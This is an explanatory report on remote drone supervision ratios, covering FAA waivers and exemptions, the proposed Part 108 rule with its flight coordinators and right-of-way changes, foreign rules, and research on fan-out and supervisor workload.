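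Moving the pilot to a control room can increase the number of observers needed. UPS Flight Forward planned to bring its pilots to a centre in Kentucky to fly drones in North Carolina, Florida and Ohio. On its existing routes, the pilot stood at one end and could help with the work there. In the company's example, a route that needed one pilot and two observers would need one remote pilot and three observers after the move. If those three observers cost $25 an hour each and served one flight at a time, they would add $18.75 to the cost of a 15-minute delivery, more than the pilot added in the earlier illustration. Assigning more aircraft to each pilot would not reduce that cost.

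UPS therefore asked to use ground-based radar instead of observers to watch the airspace. The FAA agreed in principle, subject to approval of the radar system, and noted that observers can get tired or distracted. The change would save money, but less than removing the observers might suggest, because people would still have to load and inspect the drones and check the ground for new hazards. UPS planned on two of these "ground support crewmembers" for each pilot on some routes. If the radar fails, the company must bring back observers or stop flying.

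Other companies soon received similar permissions. Daleo, a reporter for the aviation magazine *FLYING*, wrote that Zipline's 2023 approval to fly without observers could make its service easier to expand and more affordable. Daleo also reported that in 2024 the FAA let Zipline and Wing, the drone delivery company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, fly without observers in shared airspace around Dallas. The companies manage the spacing between their drones themselves, under FAA oversight, using a traffic management system separate from air traffic control.

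Operators also have to pay for control rooms. UPS planned several pilot stations and a supervisor's station in Kentucky, connected by fibre, with cable broadband and a mobile network as backups. Crew members would log in on two devices, using different mobile networks, so that they could keep talking if one failed. If the main control system failed, the pilot would transfer the drone to a backup station. A company has to buy much of this equipment before its first delivery, and with one aircraft per pilot, it needs another station for each extra drone in the air.

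Operators also need permission, which takes time to get and comes with conditions. On 13 March 2023, UPS asked the FAA to amend its exemption, and the FAA answered on 6 September, almost six months later. By then UPS had tested its radar in three rounds with the manufacturer, Raytheon. The amended exemption has 95 conditions, and failing to comply with any of them voids the whole exemption. UPS must send the FAA a report every month, and another within 24 hours of any accident, incident or unplanned event that could add to the pilot's workload, such as a pilot ordering a drone to hold because of traffic.

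Later applicants can get FAA approval more easily. According to FreightWaves' *Zipline secures key operational approval for drone package deliveries*, the FAA chose four companies with different uses for drones so that similar businesses could copy their approvals. The FAA calls the resulting short-form permissions "summary grants". AVweb's *Drone Delivery Service Wing Gets More Flight Freedom* reports that Wing received one to fly without observers. The FAA has also begun to use artificial intelligence to process waiver applications faster and with less labour. These changes make it cheaper to apply, but they don't reduce what operators spend on meeting the requirements.

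### How the FAA grants exceptions

American operators have two legal ways to fly more than one aircraft per pilot, depending mainly on whether they carry other people's goods for payment.

The simpler route is a waiver of section 107.35, which limits pilots and visual observers under Part 107 to one drone at a time. The applicant must show that the operation can be safe under the waiver's terms. But the FAA cannot grant a Part 107 waiver that lets a drone carry another person's property for hire beyond visual line of sight. Companies can use Part 107 waivers for tests, demonstrations and, in principle, deliveries of their own goods.

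A company that runs an ordinary delivery service has to become an air carrier. The FAA's *Package Delivery by Drone (Part 135)* describes a five-phase certification process, followed by an exemption or waiver for flight beyond visual line of sight. A drone without a type certificate, the FAA's approval of its design, also needs an exemption under section 44807 of the US transport code. Growth can bring further reviews. For example, Wing needed an environmental assessment, followed by the FAA's *Finding of No Significant Impact and Record of Decision* (2026), before it could amend its permissions for deliveries in Houston. The FAA counts only seven certified drone carriers.

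UPS's limit comes from its exemption, because section 107.35 does not govern air carrier flights. The exemption allows one aircraft per pilot and one operations base per pilot "unless otherwise authorized by the FAA", so the FAA can raise either number without rewriting the exemption. The FAA used to require a validation test after every increase, but in 2023 it gave itself discretion to skip the test when a change adds little complexity.

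The FAA also authorises ratios for individual pilots, and UPS may not give a pilot more aircraft or more bases than the FAA has approved for that person. The pilot's training and tests must include scenarios at the highest ratio the company wants for them. Individual approval seems sensible, since a ratio that suits an experienced pilot on familiar routes may not suit a new one. If the FAA allows a pilot to fly several aircraft at once, the company must record how long the pilot spends doing so each day, and how long at the maximum ratio. These records would be valuable evidence about workload, but the company only has to give them to the FAA, on request.

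This arrangement makes it hard for outsiders to learn what ratios carriers use. A Part 107 waiver lists its number on a public certificate, but the UPS exemption shows only the default of one, and any higher figure is in a separate authorisation. During the consultation, the Air Line Pilots Association and the National Agricultural Aviation Association complained that they could not check UPS's safety case. The FAA replied that it had reviewed the confidential material itself.

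### The ratios that regulators have approved

The limits in the FAA's Part 107 waivers for delivery companies range from six aircraft per pilot to fifty. Zipline has two current waivers. *Certificate of Waiver* (2024) allows it up to 35 aircraft per pilot, and *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) allows six for its delivery operations. Wing's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) allowed fifty, but lasted only from May to August of that year. The newest, *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2026), allows the Irish company Manna ten.

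| Operator and period | Aircraft per pilot | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| UPS Flight Forward, September 2023 to September 2025 | 1, unless the FAA authorises more | Paid deliveries below 400 feet; one operations base per pilot by default |
| Zipline, March 2024 to January 2028 | 35 | Observers watching two miles around each drone; no carriage for hire |
| Zipline, January 2025 to September 2028 | 6 | A dedicated pilot for each block of airspace; only brief flight over bystanders, with parachutes fitted |
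| Wing, May to August 2025 | 50 | Only where access is restricted to participants; normally below 200 feet |
| Manna, August 2026 to August 2029 | 10 | Pilot inside the operating area; below 210 feet; no carriage for hire |

The ratios in the two Zipline waivers mean little without their conditions. The waiver for 35 aircraft lets the drones fly out of everyone's sight but requires observers to watch the surrounding airspace, so the operation needs more people than the pilot. The waiver for six aircraft permits brief flights over bystanders and moving vehicles but does not waive the requirement to keep the drones in sight. Neither certificate explains how the FAA chose the number of aircraft it allowed. Perhaps the FAA allows fewer where a falling drone could hit a member of the public, but the waivers also rest on separate applications and may cover different equipment.

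Wing's waiver for fifty drones fits that reading, because it didn't allow anyone outside the operation to be underneath them. It also required each drone to hold at set waypoints until someone had visually confirmed its position. These conditions make the approved operation very different from fifty drones delivering to people's gardens.

The waivers for Zipline, Wing and Manna all require that a fault in one drone not endanger the others. This partly answers the objection that one pilot can't handle several emergencies at once, but it helps less when the cause is outside the drones. A sudden storm, a mobile network failure or the loss of satellite navigation can affect every drone in an area within seconds, leaving the pilot no time to deal with them one by one. The rules for such cases rely on the software. If Zipline's satellite navigation signal fails, operations under the 35-aircraft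 waiver must stop as soon as is safe. If a Zipline or Manna drone loses its link, it must follow a stored procedure. So one person can supervise many aircraft only if the aircraft can operate safely on their own in the situations where that person would be most overloaded.

At the ICAO event, Zipline reported a much higher ratio, listing one pilot for every 100 aircraft among its "key enabling approvals". It did not name the regulator, but the list appeared beside milestones in Arkansas and Texas, which suggests the FAA. It also did not give the conditions of the approval, which would matter as much as the ratio. Zipline reported no injuries or deaths in more than 2.3 million flights, but it did not break this record down by the number of aircraft per pilot. The record therefore cannot show whether flights are as safe when a pilot supervises many aircraft as when a pilot supervises one.

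Australia approved a high ratio of drones to pilots for ordinary home deliveries. Wing (2024) announced that a single pilot there could oversee up to 50 drones, more than three times its previous limit, after five years of deliveries in the country. Australia's aviation regulator, CASA, assures the public in *Drone delivery services* that operators "always have a licensed drone pilot at the helm". That was accurate, but readers may not have realised that one pilot could be overseeing 50 drones. Wing has since left Australia despite the high ratio, although the ratio may have kept the service going for longer. Nelson (2026), in *Wing quietly axes Australian drone delivery operations*, reports that Wing ended its partnership with the delivery company DoorDash in January 2026, and that a spokesperson gave growing demand in the United States as the reason.

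Canada and the European Union set lower default limits. The Canadian rules that took effect in 2019 let one pilot fly up to five drones from a single control station if the system is designed for it, and require a special certificate for more. In Europe, EASA publishes ready-made risk assessments that save operators much of the work of writing their own. One of the main ones for flight beyond visual line of sight, PDRA-G01, allows a remote pilot only one aircraft at a time. An operator that wants more can prepare a separate assessment and ask its national authority to approve it. Canada's limit of five would provide most of the saving in the cost illustration, as long as the drones were kept busy.

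Each of these approvals records what a regulator accepted for particular aircraft, places and procedures, not the most a pilot can do. Researchers have tried to measure that limit directly, for example by estimating "fan-out", the largest number of vehicles one person can control.

### Voice contact with air traffic control

Small delivery drones can share pilots partly because they rarely deal with air traffic control. They usually fly below 400 feet (120 metres), in airspace where controllers don't normally provide services. The UPS exemption forbids flight under instrument flight rules and requires only an available telephone for calling controllers. Most larger unmanned aircraft fly under instrument flight rules, and their pilots talk to controllers by radio throughout the flight.

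Lacher reports that the NASA working group saw this voice contact as a potential barrier to routine multi-aircraft operations. A pilot with several aircraft might have to follow several controllers on different frequencies, remember which instruction belongs to which aircraft, and answer each one promptly. The experts asked whether a pilot could confuse two aircraft or two controllers, and whether slow replies would force controllers to space aircraft farther apart, reducing the traffic the airspace could handle. In that case, some of the operator's saving would come at the expense of other airspace users.

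Radio time alone adds up quickly. Suppose that near an airport each aircraft receives an instruction every three minutes, and that hearing it, repeating it and acting on it takes 15 seconds. One aircraft then takes five minutes of the pilot's hour, and five aircraft take 25. That leaves more than half the hour free, but two controllers who can't hear each other will sometimes speak to the pilot at the same moment, and one will have to wait.

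The subgroup mostly looked for ways to avoid the need to talk to controllers. In much of the airspace, pilots flying under visual flight rules keep clear of other aircraft by looking out for them, without relying on controllers. The experts suggested that detect and avoid equipment, shared flight plans and automatic conflict resolution could let unmanned aircraft meet the safety purpose of those rules without a pilot's eyes. They were fairly confident that the technology was coming, since small drones will need roughly the same equipment for routine flight beyond visual line of sight. But they assumed it would become ready, and acceptable to regulators, only within the decade after the FAA's rule for such flights. They also called for more research and testing before anyone made recommendations.

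Supervising many aircraft at once is harder near airports, because controllers manage most of the traffic there. One suggestion was for controllers to approve lightly used parts of the airspace around airports in advance, so that unmanned aircraft could pass through without individual instructions. Another was to assign one pilot to each controller's sector, so that the pilot would at least have only one controller to listen to.

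The subgroup also proposed switching between shared and individual supervision. One pilot might watch twenty cargo aircraft while they cruise and hand each to a dedicated pilot before it enters busy airspace. This is probably the easiest proposal to reconcile with existing air traffic control, but the dedicated pilots reduce the saving. If each aircraft spends a tenth of its flight under a dedicated pilot, on average two of the twenty need one at any moment. The company has to pay three pilots, so each covers fewer than seven aircraft on average. If several aircraft arrive together, as cargo flights timed to meet a morning sorting shift would, it needs more pilots, who will have little to do for the rest of the day.

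## The case for putting the automated system in charge

Some companies want one pilot for twenty aircraft. A more radical view is that the pilot's role is out of date, because software flies a drone better than a person can over a radio link, so manual control adds risk. On this view, regulators should ensure safety through the design of the aircraft and the conduct of the company that runs it. The FAA adopted much of this view in Part 108, its proposed rule for routine flights beyond visual line of sight.

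In March 2022, an FAA advisory committee of drone companies, pilots' groups and others outside the agency recommended a separate rule for such flights. The committee graded the flights on a four-level scale of automation, from manual flight to flight with little or no human involvement, and wanted staff duties and training to depend on the level. The FAA (2025) published its proposal on 7 August 2025, three months after its *Drone Integration Concept of Operations* (2025) set out a plan for the next decade of routine drone flights. The proposal largely leaves out manual flight, which the committee's scale had included.

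### How a flight would work under Part 108

A company that wants to deliver parcels across a suburb would need either a permit or a certificate, according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*. The permit is for lower-risk work with a limited fleet, while the certificate involves a longer review and allows larger, heavier or faster operations. Pilot Institute, a company that trains drone pilots, reports that a delivery permit would cover up to 100 drones of no more than 55 pounds (25 kilograms) each, though one person would not necessarily be allowed to watch all 100. Flights within half a mile (800 metres) of a group of 100 people or more would need a certificate.

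The FAA would have to approve the area, and the company would have to ensure radio coverage there and have a procedure for lost radio links. Flights would stay at or below 400 feet (120 metres). The drones would not need traditional airworthiness certificates. Instead, their manufacturer would test them against standards written by industry bodies and declare that they comply, and the FAA would decide whether to accept the declaration.

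Before each flight, the company would share an "operational intent", which describes the blocks of airspace the drone will occupy and when. Software would compare these blocks with those of other drones and resolve any overlap. The company could run this service itself or buy it from an "automated data service provider", which the FAA would regulate under a companion rule, Part 146. During the flight, the system would check that the drone stayed within its blocks. The drone would also detect and automatically avoid aircraft that broadcast their position.

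According to the fact sheet, a flight coordinator would oversee flights directly and intervene if necessary. The proposal, as quoted by the drone news site DroneXL (2025), rules out sticks, yokes, throttles and rudder pedals, including the joystick controllers that hobbyists use. It would allow buttons, knobs and touchscreens, but only for "simple commands such as changes in air speed, altitude, and heading". If a drone lost power above a crowded park, a coordinator could still turn it towards a nearby river but could not steer it by hand between two trees on the bank.

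An operations supervisor would have final authority over the safety of all the company's drones but would not normally operate any of them. Neither the supervisor nor the coordinators would need an FAA pilot certificate or medical certificate. The company would decide whether a supervisor was qualified. A coordinator would need at least five hours of supervised experience with the drone model being used in the previous 12 months.

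| | Part 107 | Proposed Part 108 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible for the flight | The remote pilot in command | The company, which must appoint an operations supervisor |
| Qualification | FAA certificate, after a knowledge test | Training by the company, and five hours on the model for a coordinator |
| What a person can do in flight | Steer by hand or direct the autopilot | Order simple changes such as speed, altitude or heading |
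| Aircraft per person | One, unless the FAA waives the limit | The number in the manufacturer's instructions |
| Flight beyond visual line of sight | Only with a waiver | Routine, in approved areas |

Sources differ on how much control the manufacturer would have over the limit on aircraft per person. Pilot Institute and DroneXL both report that the manufacturer would set the ratio in its operating instructions. According to the FAA's fact sheet, the agency would also evaluate proposals to fly multiple drones case by case. Both could be true if the manufacturer sets a maximum for its design and the FAA decides whether a particular company may use it. In that case, Part 108 would simplify the present system of individual waivers less than the companies might hope.

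Staff could work up to 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week, with ten hours of continuous rest before each duty period and one day off a week. A coordinator could work three 14-hour days in a row and have eight hours left for the week. The weekly limit is the same as in the UPS exemption, so a company would need as many people as before to staff each seat. It could save on labour only by hiring people without pilot certificates and giving each of them more aircraft.

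### The FAA's reasons for doing without a pilot

In the passages DroneXL quotes, the FAA notes that an unmanned aircraft is flown from a control station, with no pilot on board to keep the flight safe. It says the industry has come to rely on technology "rather than human interaction or intervention", and concludes that it makes little sense to certify individuals when the aircraft's safety mostly depends on something else.

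This argument is stronger against requiring a pilot certificate than against requiring a pilot. If drones depend on their software, regulators should examine that software closely, and testing pilots will reveal little about it. But companies' reliance on the technology doesn't show that it is good enough to operate without someone who can take over. To judge that, the FAA needs the evidence that manufacturers would submit when they declare that a design complies, and the value of that evidence depends on industry standards.

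The FAA's comparison with Part 107 is more convincing. A pilot who passes a test of regulations and basic aviation knowledge can get a Part 107 certificate and legally take charge of a drone without ever having flown one. Part 108 would drop the official test but require five hours of practice on the type of drone. Critics who say this would put unqualified people in charge are partly wrong, because the existing certificate doesn't show that a pilot can fly. They are right that the FAA would lose an independent check, because the company would both train its coordinators and decide when they were ready.

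Delay is also a practical reason to distrust manual control at a distance. If a drone's video takes a quarter of a second to reach the pilot and the pilot's command takes as long to get back, a drone flying at 20 metres per second travels 10 metres during the delay. The pilot's reaction time adds to that distance. Near a wall or a power line, a reasonable correction can then arrive late enough to cause a collision. The onboard flight controller can react within a few hundredths of a second.

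Traffic management is another reason to put the automated system in charge. Drones can plan around each other if each one shares the blocks of airspace it plans to use. A pilot who takes manual control and leaves the planned route may fly into a block that another drone has reserved. A heading command could cause the same problem, but software can check it against the surrounding traffic before carrying it out. Continuous stick movements are much harder to check this way.

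These reasons apply to some tasks more than others. In a separate framework for aircraft automation, the FAA itself, like Shively, considers automation task by task rather than aircraft by aircraft. By that standard, a general ban on manual flying controls is a blunt rule, because it treats a parcel drone crossing farmland the same as an inspection drone that has to hold a camera two metres from a cracked bridge.

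### Whether anyone would have to be able to intervene

The FAA's 2013 roadmap assumed that the pilot would have full control or could take it at any time. A flight coordinator would not have full control and could not take it. A coordinator who tells a drone to turn ten degrees affects its flight without controlling it, and the software could presumably decide how to make the turn. Still, a drone that obeys such commands is legally automated rather than autonomous.

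Some designs might not need a coordinator. The FAA's fact sheet lists the coordinator as one of two positions that it proposes to require, at least for companies with certificates. But DroneXL reports that, under the proposal, a company would need a coordinator only if the manufacturer's operating instructions required one. The law firm Crowell & Moring likewise describes companies as appointing coordinators "as needed". If a manufacturer persuaded the FAA that its drone didn't need one, the drone could fly with nobody monitoring it.

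An unmonitored drone is not necessarily autonomous, because it might still accept commands from the operations supervisor, a dispatcher or anyone else with access to the system, who could intervene if they learned of a problem. But a company has little reason to build and maintain a control that nobody is assigned to use. The exception therefore leads towards aircraft that nobody can override, even if the FAA never explicitly permits them. It would also be laxer than Canada's rule, which requires a means of intervention. For a design that the FAA accepted as safe, the American rule might require neither a means of intervention nor a person to use it.

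Supporters of this view would consider such a design a success. EASA objects to autonomous aircraft in its open category because no authority examines them there. Under Part 108, an authority would at least review the manufacturer's evidence. The remaining disagreement is about how much evidence a regulator should need before it stops requiring a human fallback, and Part 108 leaves much of that to the standards.

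### Making the company responsible

The FAA says its proposal would move some responsibilities "from individuals to organizations". According to the law firm Pillsbury, the company would have to ensure that its staff are properly trained, whereas Part 107 places responsibility on the individual operator.

The change makes sense because the company makes most of the decisions that determine whether a supervisor can do the job, such as the choice of aircraft, the shifts and the number of drones on each screen. Part 108 would therefore reduce the mismatch between control and blame that Elish described. Industry experts in Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* also welcomed the relief from excessive liability for pilots. But they wanted operators to get more freedom when their aircraft are proven airworthy, and found the draft inconsistent on this.

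The operations supervisor would still be exposed, because the proposal makes that person "directly responsible" for the safe operation of every drone in the company, even though they may be in another building when something goes wrong. Unless supervisors can refuse a shift pattern or ground a fleet against their employer's wishes, they could become the new "moral crumple zone". Coordinators would have less to lose than certified pilots, because they would have no certificate for the FAA to suspend. They would also have less standing to refuse a flight, because someone else would have final authority.

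Soon after publication, Commercial UAV News objected that the proposal seemed to follow "the path of self-regulation", and noted that banking had already tried it. In aviation, the FAA let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Delegation was only one of several causes, but after the crashes it became much harder to assume that a manufacturer will report its own product's weaknesses.

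This worry is most concrete for the number of aircraft per coordinator. A manufacturer that allows thirty aircraft per person can sell its system more easily than one that allows ten. Some of the largest drone delivery companies, including Zipline and Wing, design their own aircraft. Such a company could set the ratio as manufacturer, use it as operator, train the coordinators who work under it and certify to itself that they were competent. The FAA would be the only outside check on the ratio.

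The proposal would require manufacturers to open their facilities and data to the FAA and to keep flight data for at least two years. Companies would have to report their flight totals every month. They would also have to report unplanned landings, loss of control or communication, and any flight that caused more than $500 of property damage. These reports and data could produce much better evidence than the current waivers. But most of that evidence would arrive after a company had started using a ratio, so the FAA would need to be willing to lower the ratio if the reports showed problems.

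Smaller operators have a different objection to the model. DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025), a law firm's survey of the public comments, reports their complaints about safety management systems, approvals for the whole organisation and other requirements that they say suit large companies. Much of the cost of a safety management system, a formal programme for finding and reducing risks, is fixed, so it may be cheap per flight for a company with 500 drones but unaffordable for one with three. According to the fact sheet, only companies with certificates would need such a system, which limits the problem, but companies with permits would still have to deal with cybersecurity, security vetting and record keeping.

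### Drone operators who want to keep the pilot

DLA Piper reports that drone industry groups and many operators objected that restricting manual control would remove a safety backstop and ground businesses whose pilots fly by hand. Drone U's *Part 108*, a training company's advice to people writing comments, argues that the restriction "contradicts safety fundamentals" and asks the FAA to keep a manual override for when conditions deteriorate.

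The complaint about existing businesses is the stronger of the two. Part 108 would end new Part 107 waivers for flight beyond visual line of sight. An inspection company that now flies by hand under such a waiver would eventually have to change its equipment and methods, even with a perfect safety record. DLA Piper found that the proposal had no clear way to move waiver holders to the new system. The proposal would also exclude most of the drones they own, because it accepts only aircraft made in the United States or in countries with a suitable airworthiness agreement. No country yet has an agreement that covers unmanned aircraft.

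How much safety a control stick adds depends on what has gone wrong. If the link has failed, neither a stick nor a button will work. If the software is flying an otherwise working drone toward a storm, a heading command is enough. Manual control has an advantage when the drone cannot determine its position but still has a fast link and clear video, so that a skilled pilot can land it by eye. Such cases do occur, and they probably make up a larger share of emergencies in close-up inspection than in parcel delivery. A delivery coordinator who had not flown by hand for months might make such an emergency worse by taking manual control.

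A counter-proposal on DroneXL (2025) would leave most of Part 108 alone and add a separate pathway for low-risk flights. A certified remote pilot would be responsible for each of these flights, and would either fly with an ordinary controller or use simple pre-programmed routes, as in mapping. This seems a sensible compromise, because it would let skilled pilots keep working where hand flying is useful without forcing delivery companies to employ pilots for drones that have no manual controls. However, if the manually flown drones had no reliable way to stay inside a planned block of airspace, they would have to keep away from the automated ones.

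DroneUp, a drone services company, goes further and opposes removing the remote pilot from Part 108. It calls "flight coordinator" an ambiguous title that lacks the rigour of established safety roles. As a fallback, it asks the FAA to rename the job "Remote Operational Control Specialist" and require more comprehensive training. This suggests that DroneUp cares more about professional standards and clear accountability than about flying by hand. The FAA could meet the fallback request without giving anyone manual control.

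### Who gives way at low altitude

The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), the notice that reopened the consultation, counted about 3,100 comments. The most common subject was right of way, the duty to avoid other aircraft, which more than half of the comments discussed.

Small drones must currently give way to all other aircraft. Part 108 would give drones priority over manned aircraft that are not broadcasting their position through ADS-B Out or an approved alternative. Drones would still have to yield to any manned aircraft that is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport, flying in the controlled airspace around busy airports, or flying above the most densely populated areas.

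The pilot of a low-flying crop-spraying aircraft may have less than four seconds to avoid a drone. That is the time left if the pilot first spots the drone at 300 metres, with the aircraft flying at 60 metres per second and the drone flying towards it at 20. The pilot gets no earlier warning from instruments, because drones are not normally allowed to transmit ADS-B, and manned aircraft have no standard way to receive the identification signal that drones broadcast instead. Pilots' groups told the FAA that this creates what DLA Piper calls a "one-way visibility gap". But the drone may not detect the aircraft either if the aircraft has no ADS-B.

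The National Agricultural Aviation Association's *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) concludes that many of the proposed rule's provisions "severely endanger low-altitude crewed aircraft". Agricultural, firefighting and balloon pilots coordinated their objections with the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, according to that association's *Aviators seek revisions to proposed drone rule*. Daleo reported that the Air Line Pilots Association also feared a greater risk to manned aircraft.

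The FAA had three ways to prevent these collisions. It could make every low-flying manned aircraft broadcast its position. It considered requiring this below 500 feet (150 metres) but decided against it because of the cost and burden. It could also make every drone detect aircraft that do not broadcast, but it proposed this only for the busiest airspace and the most densely populated areas. Many commenters said the equipment was too expensive and unproven even there. The remaining option was to make manned aircraft that do not broadcast give way to drones.

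Supporters say drones and manned aircraft will rarely meet. In a comment for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Furchtgott-Roth argued that drones would stay below 400 feet while manned aircraft must keep at least 500 feet above people, vehicles and buildings, even in sparsely populated areas. This argument works for ordinary aeroplanes over towns. But over open water or empty country, aeroplanes need only stay 500 feet from people and objects, so they may legally fly much lower where there are none. Helicopters have more freedom, and crop sprayers have to fly within a few metres of the ground, so the 500-foot minimum doesn't fully apply to the pilots most likely to meet a drone.

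This part of the proposal undermines the claim that the automated system is in charge. The FAA would take the pilot out of the drone's control station partly because technology can do the job better. But where the technology cannot detect another aircraft, the proposal would rely on that aircraft's pilot, who has no say in the system's design, to see and avoid the drone. Anyone who believes that safety should rest on the system ought to agree with AOPA here. *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that AOPA wants to keep the present right-of-way rules, which take account of how easily each aircraft can manoeuvre, and to require drones to detect other aircraft whether or not those aircraft broadcast.

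DroneUp would also drop the priority for drones, but would require all manned aircraft to carry some form of electronic identification. That might well work, but the people already using the airspace would have to pay for it. Cheap portable transmitters could reduce the cost, and many commenters were interested in them. In January 2026 the FAA asked which of these devices already existed and whether any could warn the user when they stopped working. A silent failure would be dangerous because the pilot would expect the drone to move away, while the drone's software would treat the airspace as empty.

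### A rule that is still not final

Congress ordered the FAA in 2024 to propose a rule by September of that year and to issue the final version within 16 months of the proposal. The FAA published the proposal almost 11 months late. DLA Piper calculated that an executive order required a final rule by about March or April 2026. Instead, the FAA spent part of that winter collecting more comments on right of way. Ryan reported that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between manned and unmanned aircraft.

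The final text went to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July 2026. It was still under review on the morning of 8 December, the day after the deadline set by Congress. On 7 December the drone industry's main association, AUVSI, called for the government to publish Part 108 and Part 146, and repeated that existing waiver holders need a way to move to the new system. The FAA may have changed the coordinator's controls, the staffing exception or the right-of-way rules since the proposal. Until it publishes the final text, companies have to keep using waivers and exemptions, nearly all of which name a responsible pilot.

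### China's pilotless passenger aircraft

China has already approved an aircraft that carries passengers without a pilot on board. The EH216-S, made by the Guangzhou company EHang, is a two-seat electric aircraft with 16 rotors and no flight controls for its passengers. China's aviation authority certified the design in October 2023. In March 2025 the authority issued operating certificates to two companies linked to EHang, allowing them to begin paid passenger flights, starting with short sightseeing trips.

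EHang calls the EH216-S an "autonomous aerial vehicle", but says staff in a ground command centre monitor the flights and can intervene in an emergency. By that description, the aircraft is automated rather than autonomous in ICAO's sense. However, the description comes from the manufacturer, and intervening could mean anything from choosing a new route to ordering an immediate landing.

The Chinese approval is good evidence that a regulator can accept software as the normal pilot, even with passengers on board, but not that one has accepted a passenger flight that nobody can stop. The first sightseeing services also fly short, fixed routes from a few prepared sites, which the operator can survey in advance. A delivery company under Part 108 would carry no passengers, but it might fly to thousands of gardens.

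## How many aircraft one person can supervise

Regulators set limits ranging from one aircraft per person to fifty or more, and their approvals rarely include a reason for the number. Researchers have tried to calculate a limit from how long an aircraft can fly without attention, how long a person needs to deal with it, and how long it waits for that person. For two decades their estimates mostly fell between two and twelve vehicles. In some recent studies people coped with many more, but only where each aircraft needed very little from them.

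### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

The simplest estimate needs two measurements. Neglect time (NT) is how long, on average, a vehicle can operate without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person then needs to work out the problem, choose a response and get the vehicle working properly again. Fan-out, the estimated limit, combines them:

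Fan-out = NT / IT + 1

Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, trace the formula to work on ground robots by Olsen, Goodrich and Wood. Suppose each drone in a fleet flies by itself for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of a supervisor's attention, perhaps to approve a change of route. During those ten minutes, the supervisor can deal with five other drones, so the fan-out is 10/2 + 1 = 6. A supervisor with six drones has no free time, because the first needs attention again just as the supervisor finishes with the last.

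Utilisation is the share of working time a person spends on tasks. Each drone in the example takes two minutes out of every twelve, or a sixth of the supervisor's time, so six drones bring utilisation to 100%. Many researchers put the limit for good performance at about 70%. Four drones take 67% of the supervisor's time and five take 83%, so a 70% limit allows four.

The figure of six also depends on some unrealistic conditions listed by Nehme and Cummings: the supervisor must respond to every request immediately, never sit idle while a vehicle needs help, and always attend to the right vehicle. If two drones need help at the same moment, at least one of those conditions fails. The formula also leaves out how well the whole fleet does its job. A company might get its best results with fewer drones than the fan-out allows, because extra aircraft cost money and may add little.

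### Waiting for attention

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added wait time (WT), the time a vehicle spends needing help before anyone starts to help it. A vehicle may wait in a queue because the supervisor is busy with another one. It may also wait because the supervisor has lost awareness of the situation and hasn't noticed the problem. Their corrected formula is:

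Fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each drone in the example waits three minutes on average, the estimate becomes 10/(2 + 3) + 1 = 3, half the original figure.

The correction makes most sense for problems that nobody notices. If a supervisor sits idle for three minutes without realising that a drone needs help, no drone gets their attention during that time. But when a drone waits in a queue, the supervisor is working on another drone, and the formula already counts that work as the other drone's interaction time. Adding the queueing time counts some of the supervisor's time twice, which makes the estimate too low. Applying the 70% limit and the full wait correction together would also be a mistake, because the limit is partly meant to leave slack for queues.

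Cummings and Mitchell measured the waits in a simulation with 12 people, nine of whom had experience as pilots. Each supervised four military drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The drones flew planned routes, and the participants changed the plans when something unexpected happened. One 30-minute session contained seven such events and the other contained 13. Three participants used each of the four decision aids. The simplest aid was a table of text. The most automated one armed and fired the weapons unless the participant vetoed the action within 30 seconds, an arrangement known as management by exception.

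Waits caused by unnoticed problems averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for queues. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. When Cummings and Mitchell put the waits from the harder session into their formula, estimated capacity fell by between 36% and 67%, depending on the decision aid. Even the group with management by exception, which had the least to do, lost 36%, mostly because people didn't notice problems.

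Only three people used each aid, so the experiment is weak evidence about which aid is best. The percentages are also reductions in a calculated limit, since nobody in the experiment supervised more than four drones.

In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) compared the formulas with what people could do. Twelve people directed teams of two, four, six or eight simulated robots through a maze for eight minutes at a time. Participants scored a point for each object a robot brought out and lost one for each robot still inside when time ran out. To pick up an object, they had to find a city on a map, which stood in for identifying something in video.

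The number of objects collected rose with team size up to six robots and then levelled off. Teams of six or eight lost more robots than teams of two or four, so the best size was between four and six. None of the four prediction methods that Crandall and Cummings tried consistently predicted a best size in that range. The estimates from simple fan-out rose with the number of robots people were controlling when the researchers took the measurements. The version with wait times gave steadier estimates, but they were too low, as one would expect if it counts queueing twice.

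Simple fan-out failed because neglect time changes with the number of robots a person supervises. People with only two robots had time to spare and kept changing routes that were already good enough, which cut the neglect periods short. With eight robots, they left each one alone until it arrived. A drone company that measures neglect time with two aircraft per person could therefore badly underestimate how well the same person would manage six, so it has to test the ratio it plans to use.

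### Why delays grow so quickly

Fan-out treats requests for help as if they came one after another at convenient intervals. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, deals with requests that arrive at random. In its basic model, the average wait before a supervisor starts on a task is:

Average wait = average task time × utilisation / (1 − utilisation)

For two-minute tasks, the formula gives these waits:

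| Utilisation | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 minutes |
| 70% | 4 minutes 40 seconds |
| 80% | 8 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes |
| 95% | 38 minutes |
| 99% | 3 hours 18 minutes |

Tasks wait roughly twice as long each time a supervisor's spare time halves, because the supervisor can only clear a backlog in spare time. At 80% utilisation, a supervisor has 12 spare minutes an hour. At 90% there are only six, so backlogs last longer and new tasks arrive before the old ones are finished.

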